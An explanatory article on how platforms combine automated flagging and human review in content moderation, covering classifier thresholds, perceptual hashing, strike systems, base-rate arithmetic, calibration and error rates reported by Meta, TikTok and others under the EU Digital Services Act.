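# Human review of automated content-moderation decisions: bans, attribution and reports to the police

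## What happens between an automated flag and a permanent ban?

Content moderation means finding material that breaks an online service's rules and acting on it. On large platforms, software does most of this work because users post far more than any staff could read. It not only finds material but also removes posts, restricts accounts and sometimes closes them permanently. Many platforms were rapidly adopting such systems by the spring of 2020, one month into the COVID-19 pandemic (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*). People still disagree about when a trained person should check the software's decisions, especially when the result is a permanent ban, a public claim about who runs an account, or a report to the police.

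Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless pictures, including chessboards and video game screenshots, according to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026). Discord had meant only to pause uploads while an employee looked at each picture. A bug turned the pause into a ban and then stopped the ban from lifting automatically, as the company admitted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

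### From detection to appeal

A more ordinary case illustrates the usual stages. In May 2026 Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer in Invercargill, New Zealand, posted on Facebook that he was looking for a paid babysitter. The same day Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, suspended his account, with a notice about people who "exploit others for profit" and examples such as sex trafficking and forced labour. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) reports his story and his guess that the babysitter post was the cause. The stages described below are those such a post would normally go through, pieced together from what Meta has published, and McDowall's post may have been handled differently.

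First, another user reports the post or software flags it, sometimes by matching it against known forbidden files. A flag on a few lines of text about childcare most likely comes from a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to predict whether an item breaks a particular rule. For most types of violation, Meta's software finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before anyone reports it, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, last updated in 2023. Meta also lets software settle some user reports without human review.

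Hash matching works and fails differently from classifying. A program computes a short digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files. Any change to the file stops an exact hash from matching, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which survive small edits. PetaPixel, drawing on the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the typical method. The program turns the image grey, shrinks it to a much lower resolution, divides it into squares and gives each square a value for its brightness relative to its neighbours. Two copies of one photograph then have similar fingerprints, but two unrelated pictures may too. A chessboard, for example, keeps few distinguishing features after this processing. This may be what went wrong at Discord, which mentioned only "similarity matching". *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for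 Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a complaint from a user who claimed to have been permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material after posting a screenshot from Minecraft.

A classifier outputs a score, which people often read as the probability of a violation. Suppose the babysitter post scores 0.97 for human exploitation. That score alone does not affect McDowall. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a design in which a separate program takes the score and either deletes the post, demotes it (so that fewer people see it) or sends it to human reviewers. The program needs a threshold, a score above which it acts. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) says the system may remove a post itself if it rates the post a near-certain violation, and that it ranks less certain cases for human reviewers. With invented numbers, a platform might remove everything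 above 0.95, queue everything between 0.6 and 0.95, and leave the rest alone. It would then remove the babysitter post without human review.

No similarity threshold eliminates errors. Meta illustrates this with three pictures that look almost the same: a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a version in which two changed words make the headline accurate. With a loose threshold, the software will remove all three, including the accurate one. If Meta tightens the threshold, the misleading screenshot gets through.

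Posts in the middle band wait in a queue, which Meta orders by how much harm the post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Where context matters, as with bullying between people who know each other, Meta sends the post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass it to specialists, according to the company's *How review teams work*. The wait can be long. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used the public moderation log of the social network Bluesky to time its labels, which hide a post or put a warning on it. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". They read long delays as a sign of human involvement, which is reasonable but indirect, since a label can also come late because nobody reported the post sooner.

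While a flag awaits review, a platform may do nothing or impose a temporary hold, which is a reversible restriction that lasts until someone decides the case. Discord's intended pause on uploads is an example. A suspension for a fixed period, such as seven days, differs from a hold because it is already a penalty and ends on a set date whether or not anyone has looked at the evidence.

The penalty, the notice and the appeal come next. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, a person whose account has been disabled sees a message at login, which also tells them whether they can request another review. Notices vary widely in detail. McDowall learned which rule Meta believed he had broken. TechRadar's *It feels almost sick to me* reports that Jasmine Ault, who lost 20 years of photographs and contacts, was told only that she had broken the rules, and that minutes after she appealed she was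 told the case was permanently closed. McDowall paid $72 for a subscription that promised access to a human agent, raised his question five times and was then blocked.

### Strikes and single violations

A post can lead to a ban by two routes, and Meta's published rules illustrate both. The slower one is through strikes, which are marks against an account for earlier violations. Under *Counting strikes*, Meta gives no strike for most violations in posts more than 90 days old (four years for the more severe kinds), and it may count several removals at once as a single strike if it did not notify the user of each. Every strike expires after a year. For eligible rules, Meta lets a first offender choose between an appeal and a short educational exercise that removes the strike.

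Penalties rise with the count. Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives this ladder for most violations on Facebook:

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of particular features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | One day without posting or commenting |
| 8 | Three days |
| 9 | Seven days |
| 10 or more | Thirty days |

If the violations continue after that, Meta disables the account. The exact threshold is unclear. *Disabling accounts* lists both possible removal and the 30-day restrictions for anything beyond five strikes. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised this mismatch in June 2026. The ladder also applies only to Facebook. Meta told the Board for its decision *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) that the only step before a ban on Instagram is a block on live broadcasting. That step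 affects only users with more than 1,000 followers, because others cannot broadcast live.

The other route to a ban is a single violation that is grave enough. Child sexual exploitation is Meta's standard example. The company told the Oversight Board that it can also close an account at once for severe safety risks, dealing in high-risk drugs, or human exploitation, which is the rule in McDowall's notice. In the case before the Board, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. His account was close to the strike threshold but had not crossed it. Internal experts reviewed the two posts and the account's history, and Meta closed the account for the threats.

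A ban by strikes rests on several decisions. Any of them may be wrong, but the user normally gets a notice and a chance to object each time, and Meta withdraws the strike if the objection succeeds. A ban for a grave violation rests on one decision and comes without earlier warning, so a user whom a machine has wrongly banned learns of the mistake by being locked out.

Some bans do not depend on anything the user posted. Meta may act against people who liked or saved forbidden material, or who belonged to a group it removed under its more severe policies. Under its *Account Integrity* policy, it may also close accounts that share an owner with a disabled account or have close links to a network of offenders. In those cases the evidence is a claim about who is behind an account, which a reviewer cannot check by reading only the posts.

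### Where a person can step in

A person can enter this process before the ban, after it, or from outside the individual case altogether.

In confirming review, a person examines the evidence before a lasting measure takes effect. Only this check can spare an innocent user the loss entirely. It would probably have spared McDowall, since most adults can tell a babysitting job from forced labour. But the review takes time, and a real threat stays online in the meantime unless the platform imposes a hold. It also doesn't catch violations that the software never flagged. The platform also has to apply the reviewer's decision to the account. At Discord, the bug kept bans in place that the review should have lifted.

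An appeal starts only when the user asks for one, after the damage has begun, but it can bring in new information. Lauren Anderson, a Denver professor, woke to a warning that somebody in New York had logged in to her Facebook account, and within hours Meta had disabled it. Her husband later found logins from unfamiliar addresses in her account data, along with signs that the intruder had uploaded illegal images, according to Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*. A reviewer who saw only the images would have had good reason to confirm the ban. Showing that someone else had used the account required her side of the story, which she could give in an appeal. She says the appeal was rejected almost immediately. Meta had stated in March 2026, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts,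 but a user cannot tell from outside whether a person did. As the Oversight Board pointed out, an appeal that feeds the same inputs through the same automated process is no check on the original decision. Even a good appeal process helps only users who know how to file.

A sample audit checks the system rather than a particular user's complaint. Auditors draw decisions at random, judge them afresh and count the errors. Meta says it does something similar. Before it lets a new model enforce rules, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and it keeps tracking accuracy afterwards. Meta reports that in its own early tests, its newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. An audit comes too late to help the people in the sample, but it can find a repeated fault if the auditors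 look in the right place. An audit of Discord's image matching alone would have found some false matches, which the company expected anyway. Finding the bug required checking whether the accounts that reviewers had cleared were open again, and the wrongful bans ran from May until July.

### What a mistake costs, and whom

The value of a late correction depends on what the company has done in the meantime. A ban is the easiest action to undo because the company can reopen the account, but it cannot restore the time the user lost. McDowall could not pause his advertisements while locked out, so Meta kept charging him, for a total of $1,319.39, and he estimated his lost bookings at more than $6,000. A nutrition coach in the same FutureFive article got her accounts back after nine months and then learned that the trigger had been a picture of her toddler on a beach. Users bear nearly all of these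 losses. When a platform wrongly leaves a dangerous account open, the person it targets is harmed instead. The journalist under the bullseye had to use personal contacts at Meta before anyone reviewed the threats.

Threat attribution is a claim about which person, group or state is behind an account. A company can keep the claim internal or publish it. If the company only uses it internally to justify closing linked accounts, the decision is about as reversible as any other ban. If the company publishes a name, it can later issue a correction, but it can't control who reads the correction or undo what governments and newspapers have already done with the claim. A false attribution harms whoever was named, who may never have held an account on the service.

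A report to the police or a child-protection body is the hardest action to take back. The company can tell the recipient that it made a mistake, but the recipient already has the user's details and decides independently what to do with them. A wrong report can lead to an investigation of the user and their household, and it takes up investigators' time, but failing to report can leave a victim in danger. One flag for child sexual exploitation may trigger both a ban and a report, so a user who wins an appeal and gets the account back can still be named in a case file.

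### Measuring the errors

Four measures describe how often automated flagging goes wrong. Suppose a platform's software checks 1,000 accounts, 20 of which break a rule. It flags 30 accounts, 15 of them correctly. The base rate is the share of checked accounts that break the rule, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that break the rule, here 15 of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking accounts that the software flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the software flags, here 15 of 980, or about 1.5%.

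The platform in this example could truthfully say that it leaves more than 98% of innocent users alone, even though half the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Precision can also be high while recall is low. Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels, a precision of 0.837. In a random sample of another 1,000 posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, which puts its recall at 0.222. The researchers judged the posts themselves, and another group might define "rude" differently, but a gap that large is hard to explain by differences in judgment. Neither confirming review nor appeals would have revealed it, because both start with something the system has already flagged.

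## What does a high score prove about the person flagged?

In the example of 1,000 accounts, one account in fifty broke a rule and half the flags were wrong. Violations serious enough for an immediate ban or a police report are much rarer, so most flags for them can be wrong even if the software makes fewer mistakes than in the example.

### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how precision depends on the other three measures. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Of all the accounts a platform checks, the software correctly flags a share of r × b and wrongly flags a share of f × (1 − b). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

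precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a platform checks 10 million accounts for a violation that one account in 10,000 commits. That makes 1,000 violating accounts and 9,999,000 innocent ones. If the software catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent accounts, it produces 900 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that actually committed the violation, is about 8%.

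The flag is still informative because it raises the chance that a given account is violating from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12. That is a good reason to review the account, but not to close it. People can easily overestimate this chance by assuming that because the software is right about 99.9% of innocent people, it is 99.9% likely to be right about a flagged person.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. The odds of a violation start at 1 to 9,999. A violating account is 900 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one (90% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to 900 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 11. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, by how many times as often it appears among flagged violators as among flagged innocent people.

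A company can measure its software's precision by auditing a sample of flagged items, even if it doesn't know the base rate. Recall is harder to measure, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains, because auditors must search through everything the software didn't flag, where perhaps one item in 1,000 is a violation.

### What a reviewer adds

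If a reviewer then examines every flagged account and confirms 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 810 violators and about 500 innocent people remain flagged. Precision rises to about 62%.

Suppose instead that the reviewer sees the software's score before she looks at the account, trusts it, and confirms half of the false flags. If everything else stays the same, about 5,000 innocent people lose their accounts along with the 810 violators. The one-half figure is invented, and experiments on how much reviewers actually rely on a machine's output come later.

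| Who decides | Violators banned | Innocent people banned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Software, then a reviewer who judges for herself | 810 | about 500 | 62% |
| Software, then a reviewer who leans on the score | 810 | about 5,000 | 14% |

The company pays for 10,900 reviews in each of the last two rows. In the odds calculation, the first reviewer multiplies the odds by 18 and the second by 1.8. A reviewer who approved everything would multiply them by one, leaving them unchanged.

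A second check helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's errors. The 5% in the example is the reviewer's error rate on innocent accounts that the software has wrongly flagged, which are the ones that look most like violators. If a company tests its reviewers on innocent accounts drawn at random, it will probably measure a lower error rate than they have on the flagged ones.

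A reviewer's independence also depends on what they can see. Even a careful reviewer would have repeated the software's mistake if they had seen only the images from Lauren Anderson's hijacked account.

Running the same model again is a particularly weak second check. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) had a cheap commercial moderation model score the same comments five times. The scores for a comment typically differed by about 0.01, so five matching scores from that model provide little more evidence than one.

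### When 0.99 does not mean 99%

A platform can skip this arithmetic and treat an account's score as the probability of a violation only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the cases scored 0.99 are violations. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated, and their high scores usually overstate the probability.

Yadav compared the commercial model's scores for 142,658 public comments with the share of human raters who had called each comment toxic. On average, only 49% of raters called a comment toxic when the model scored it 0.97. Refitting the scores to the human data cut the average gap between the two measures on ordinary traffic from 0.33 to 0.13. The model was similarly overconfident on hate-speech data from another platform. The share of raters is an imperfect measure of the truth, since a comment that divides raters evenly may have no correct label, but such a split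 doesn't justify banning the comment's author automatically. One sarcastic comment scored 0.96 although only 30% of raters found it toxic. A platform that removes everything above 0.95 and sends only the middle band to reviewers would have removed that comment without human review.

Part of the problem is easy to fix. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six open language models, all small or dated by 2026 standards, on about 1,400 items and found all six overconfident. Fitting a single number per model to pull its scores towards the middle reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision. But an average error can hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. One of the models flagged 85% of harmless items. Before the correction, its confidence was off by only 0.03 on harmful items but by 0.73 on harmless ones, the cases where a confirming review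 is supposed to protect the person flagged.

Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. Yadav tested 14 leading models on 56 comments and found calibration errors from about 0.05 to 0.19, but that is too few comments to rank the models with confidence.

Even perfect calibration holds only for the mix of cases it was measured on. Hu's test set, like many, is half harmful and half harmless. The odds on such a set start even, so a correct score of 0.99 means that the evidence multiplies the odds of a violation by 99. On the platform where one account in 10,000 is violating, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. A company therefore has to calibrate on its own traffic, and recalibrate when that traffic changes.

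Scores can also be less useful when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), one such model put 99.8% of its scores at practically zero or one. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this happens because the reasoning often already contains the verdict, so the final score mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. A platform then can't become more cautious by raising the threshold a little. In the 2026 paper, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall when limited to 1% false positives. The paper's own model, which outputs just a label, had an average calibration error of 4.3%, so a usable score is possible.

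### New content and other languages

Calibration describes how a classifier did on cases that people have already labelled, and a new kind of violation has no such cases. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, raises this objection to European plans to scan private messages for child abuse images that nobody has catalogued. She argues that nobody can establish the software's accuracy beforehand, even in principle, because there are no labelled examples to test it against. Image classifiers also learn whatever patterns predict the label in their training data, and she reports that classifiers for abuse material flag babies in nappies and flowers. Her argument is strongest before deployment. Once a system is running, people can judge a sample of what it flags to estimate its precision on new material, but what it misses stays mostly unknown.

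A threshold can also fail when the language changes. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) used 3,017 English statements that people had labelled as hateful or not. Software rewrote each one in the kind of Tamil-English mix many people use online. The researchers trained a detector and chose its thresholds using English examples. It flagged anything scoring above 0.80, allowed anything below 0.031 and sent the rest to a reviewer. The researchers then ran both versions of every statement through it.

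The detector's action changed for about 27% of the statements when they were put into mixed language. False flags on harmless statements rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, and the share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%. For example, the detector allowed an English sentence describing Pacific Islanders as an indigenous racial group but flagged the mixed version. The share of real hate it let through fell from 4.0% to 1.1%. The same thresholds had therefore become stricter for people who write in mixed language, though nobody at the platform would have decided on that.

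When the statements were entirely in Tamil, false flags stayed at about the English level (6.0%), but 63.7% of statements went to review. Review protects Tamil speakers only if the platform has reviewers who read Tamil. A second detector did far worse on the mixed text, where its false flags on harmless statements rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the machine-written versions as poor, so results for real posts may be better or worse.

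### What a hash match proves

A hash match is usually better evidence than a classifier's score, at least about the file. In *SoK*, a survey of moderation on encrypted services, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) suggest that a service using a classifier instead of matching may therefore need to choose a weaker response.

An exact match is close to conclusive evidence that two files are the same. MD5, a common method, assigns each file one of 2^128 possible fingerprints, so the chance that two unrelated files share a fingerprint by accident is about 1 in 3 × 10^38. Farid (2021), in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, calls an accidental match "exceedingly unlikely".

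Similarity matching accepts any two fingerprints that are close enough, so it loses much of that certainty. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) notes that the method compares pictures, not the things in them, so two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports that one common method gave nearly identical fingerprints to unrelated pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. Horizontal stripes caused similar errors, which makes Discord's trouble with chessboards less surprising.

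*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested methods for matching copies of images. With perceptual hashes, the scores for true copies were close to those for unrelated images near the threshold. Newer methods based on machine learning kept the two sets of scores well apart.

The chance of a false match also depends on the length of the list, because a scanner compares each upload with every entry. Companies often quote an error rate of one in a trillion for matching abuse images, but Wilde notes that the figure has no published methodology, so outsiders can't tell whether it is per comparison or per picture. The US clearing house NCMEC has shared more than nine million hashes. If the rate is per comparison, an innocent picture checked against nine million entries has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of a false match, and a service that handles billions of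 pictures would flag many innocent ones.

A match is also only as reliable as the database entry it matches. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* distinguishes "verified" hashes, made from images that someone had determined to be intimate image abuse by the time the hashes entered the database, from unverified ones. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) therefore recommends more human review where a service uses unverified hashes or sets its matching to catch as much as possible. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) reports that attackers can also sabotage matching by constructing images whose hashes match those of other images under PhotoDNA and PDQ, two widely used methods.

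A person can correct most of these errors by opening the file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists human verification as a remedy for false matches. This check is independent of the file's fingerprint because the reviewer looks at the image itself and can see that it shows, for example, a chessboard.

A reviewer can't tell who uploaded a file by opening it. Wilde, citing the head of the unit, reports that in 2024 specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used the accounts to post abuse material. The software may have been right about every file, and a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. A file also reveals little about its origin. Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in E2EE Services* (2024) notes that an image sent from London need not come from London. And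 the fingerprint is the same whether the sender is an abuser or somebody forwarding the picture in alarm to ask what to do. To work out who sent a file and why, a reviewer needs login records, the surrounding messages and sometimes the user's own account of what happened.

### Many posts, one account

Platforms mostly score posts, but they ban accounts. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, and that its errors are independent of each other. The chance that an innocent user with n posts gets at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999^n:

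| Harmless posts | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per post is therefore very different from 0.1% per account, the rate in the first example. To achieve 0.1% per account for users with 1,000 posts each, the software could wrongly flag only about one post in a million. The difference matters most where one violation is enough for a ban, because the most active users then run the greatest risk of being wrongly banned.

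In a strike system, ten strikes against one user may all come from the same software mistake. If errors fell at random, at one per 1,000 posts, an innocent user would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of collecting ten false strikes in 1,000 posts. But errors often aren't random. Software that misreads chessboards may flag a chess teacher every day, and if it misreads one user's dialect in 10% of posts, 100 harmless posts will bring that user ten flags on average. A reviewer should check whether the strikes share a cause before treating them as a pattern of bad behaviour.

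### When a score can be enough

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* disputes this concern, arguing that radar guns and airport scanners also raise false alarms but stay in use, with procedures that shield the innocent from the consequences. Critics had predicted large numbers of false positives from PhotoDNA, which the Centre says never came. Nearly 500 researchers warned in a 2025 letter that detection of abuse images cannot work reliably across hundreds of millions of users (covered in Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*). The Centre has a point about matching against known files, where errors are fewest, but its argument relies on procedures that protect the innocent, including a confirming review.

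The case for letting software act alone is stronger for bulk spam, because spam is common. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes a system where about 5% of accounts were abusive in some way, and adds that accounts linked to child abuse are probably orders of magnitude rarer. If 5% of the accounts in the first example were abusive, the same software would produce 450,000 true flags and 9,500 false ones, and precision would rise from 8% to 98%.

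At that level, the reviewer from before would do more harm than good by a simple count. She would clear about 9,000 innocent accounts but also 45,000 spammers, and she would have to read 459,500 cases. The signal is also more direct. If the rule forbids sending the same link to 5,000 strangers, a program that counts messages detects the violation itself, without having to infer anyone's intent. Even if a hijacker sent the messages, the platform has good reason to suspend the account at once, though not to close it permanently. However, there are almost as many wrongly flagged users as in the first example, and without a confirming review these 9,500 people have to rely on an appeal.

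## How often are automated enforcement decisions wrong?

Most of the error rates so far were invented for illustration or came from researchers' tests, but Meta has published measured rates since December 2025. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of its actions against posts and other content on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, which means about one in every eleven or twelve was a mistake. These figures include decisions by Meta's staff as well as its software. No company appears to publish an equivalent figure for permanent bans.

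### How Meta measures its mistakes

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), Meta samples the content it has acted on, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. The share they label as violating is an estimate of precision, which Meta expresses as a range that should contain the true value 95 times out of 100.

That range accounts only for random sampling error. It leaves out labellers' mistakes, which Meta admits happen but says don't usually affect the result, and changes in what Meta teaches its labellers to count as a violation. In the third quarter of 2025, nudity seemed to become more common on both platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. A similar change could raise or lower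 the measured precision even if the software stayed the same.

In that quarter, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so Instagram seems to have improved noticeably by mid-2026. But a company can also raise its precision by acting only on the clearest cases and leaving more harmful posts up. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* makes this objection to Meta's 2025 results and notes that its proactive action against bullying had fallen by 20%.

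### One in ten and one in a thousand

Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and that about one removal in ten was wrong. Both can be true because the rates have different denominators. If users publish 10,000 posts and Meta removes 90 of them, nine by mistake, the nine are 10% of the removals but only 0.09% of the posts. The rate for all content indicates how likely a new post is to be wrongly removed, and the rate for removals indicates how likely a removal is to be a mistake.

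According to a press report, Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta made more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook that quarter and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company estimates such totals but doesn't give any. The reported totals fit the percentages. At 90% precision, 36.5 million mistakes imply about 365 million removals, which is plausible for a platform that acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam every quarter.

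Meta estimates the total number of wrongful removals by measuring precision for each kind of violation, multiplying each error rate by the number of removals of that kind, and adding the results. It separates them because their volumes differ so much. Facebook acts on fewer than 10 million pieces of content a quarter for violence and incitement, a small fraction of the spam it acts on, so overall precision is a poor guide to precision for rarer and graver violations. If, hypothetically, Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision, overall precision would be 91%, although 40% of the removals for violence would be wrong.

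The share of removals made by software also varies by type of violation. In the EU in the first half of 2025, software accounted for 81% of Facebook's removals of unpaid content, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The share was 99% for spam, 77% for child sexual exploitation and only 11% for violence and incitement. An average error rate across all violations therefore combines the errors of very different processes.

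Averaging over time can hide errors too. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" of the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta didn't explain what the bug did or how long it lasted. If mistakes doubled for two days, the total for the quarter would rise by only about 2%.

### Error rates in EU reports

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*). Since the second half of 2025 they have had to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected the first reports to use this template from eight of the largest social media platforms for *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). Besides precision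 and recall, the reports give accuracy, the share of all the software's decisions that were right, including decisions to leave something alone.

The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms. The last is a rough calculation from those three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
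| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about three quarters |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about three quarters |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

TikTok's row shows how the calculation works. For every 100 violations, its software caught 93.8, missed 6.2 and wrongly flagged about 2.3 harmless items, a total of 8.5 errors. An accuracy of 91.8% means 8.2 errors for every 100 items, whether violating or harmless. Dividing 8.2 by 8.5 shows that about 96 of every 100 items must have been violations.

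The calculation assumes that each platform calculated all three measures on the same items. Snapchat can't have done so, because software with the precision and recall it reported would have an accuracy of at least 89%, which is higher than the figure it reported. It may have averaged results from different countries, and other platforms may have done something similar.

If the assumption roughly holds for the rest, the platforms tested their software on very different material. Facebook's test material looks like ordinary traffic, where violations are rare, while TikTok's looks like a collection of items that had already been picked out as suspicious. Flagging every item in such a collection would give a precision of 96%, so TikTok's 97.6% is less impressive than Facebook's 96%. TikTok's recall would also leave out violations that weren't in the collection. Facebook's software missed almost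 half of the violations.

The accuracy figures are even less useful. YouTube reported that its software caught about three in every 2,000 violations in users' content but was 98.9% accurate, which is no more accurate than software that never flagged anything would have been.

Definitions also changed between reports. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) claimed an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. For the second half, 97.6% of its automated decisions later proved correct, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, which matches the precision in the table. The apparent error rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4%, but TikTok had also switched to the new template and begun to count comments, so its software may not have become any worse. TikTok made about 112 million removals in the second half, 93.8% of them by software alone, so an error rate of 2.4% would mean about 2.5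 million mistakes.

Software alone made 94.1% of TikTok's about 104 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2026, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok had 41% fewer human moderators for the EU than in October 2024.

Outsiders can't make even this rough estimate for several other platforms. The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues found large discrepancies between the database and the platforms' reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its rules, but the database holds only about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual,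 although it supposedly made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible.

### What reversals reveal

Over two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, approved 42% of its EU users' appeals and rejected 48%, and the rest were duplicates.

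TikTok's reinstatement rates are much lower, but they are shares of all removals, while the EU figure of 30% is a share of the decisions that users appealed. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 188.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated about 6.3 million (3.3%) after appeals, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*. In the third quarter of 2025, it reinstated 4.4% of the 204.5 million videos it removed, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*.

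The true error rate may be far from both the share of appeals that succeed and the share of removals that are reversed. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrong. Of the 100 users whose posts were wrongly removed, 40 appeal, as do 45 of the 900 who did break a rule. Reviewers restore 32 of the 40 wrongly removed posts and, by mistake, two of the other 45. Then 34 of 85 appeals, or 40%, have succeeded, and the platform has reversed 3.4% of its removals, but the true error rate is 10%.

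The share of appeals that succeed overstates the error rate because people who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. The share of removals reversed understates it because most wronged users never appeal. Some may not have the option. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta doesn't allow appeals where there are "extreme safety concerns", and these cases presumably involve some of the gravest accusations.

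Reversals also don't always correct mistakes. Meta restores some content because circumstances have changed, and Automattic's approved appeals include decisions that it altered but didn't withdraw. But appeal figures leave out content that Meta restores after finding a mistake itself.

Reversals can still be a useful check on a company's other claims. TikTok's reinstatements in the third quarter of 2025 amounted to 4.4% of removed videos, nearly double the 2.4% error rate for its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of that year. The figures may not conflict, because the first covers videos worldwide and the second covers only the EU and includes comments. But the gap is a reason not to assume that the 2.4% rate also applies to videos worldwide.

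Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026.

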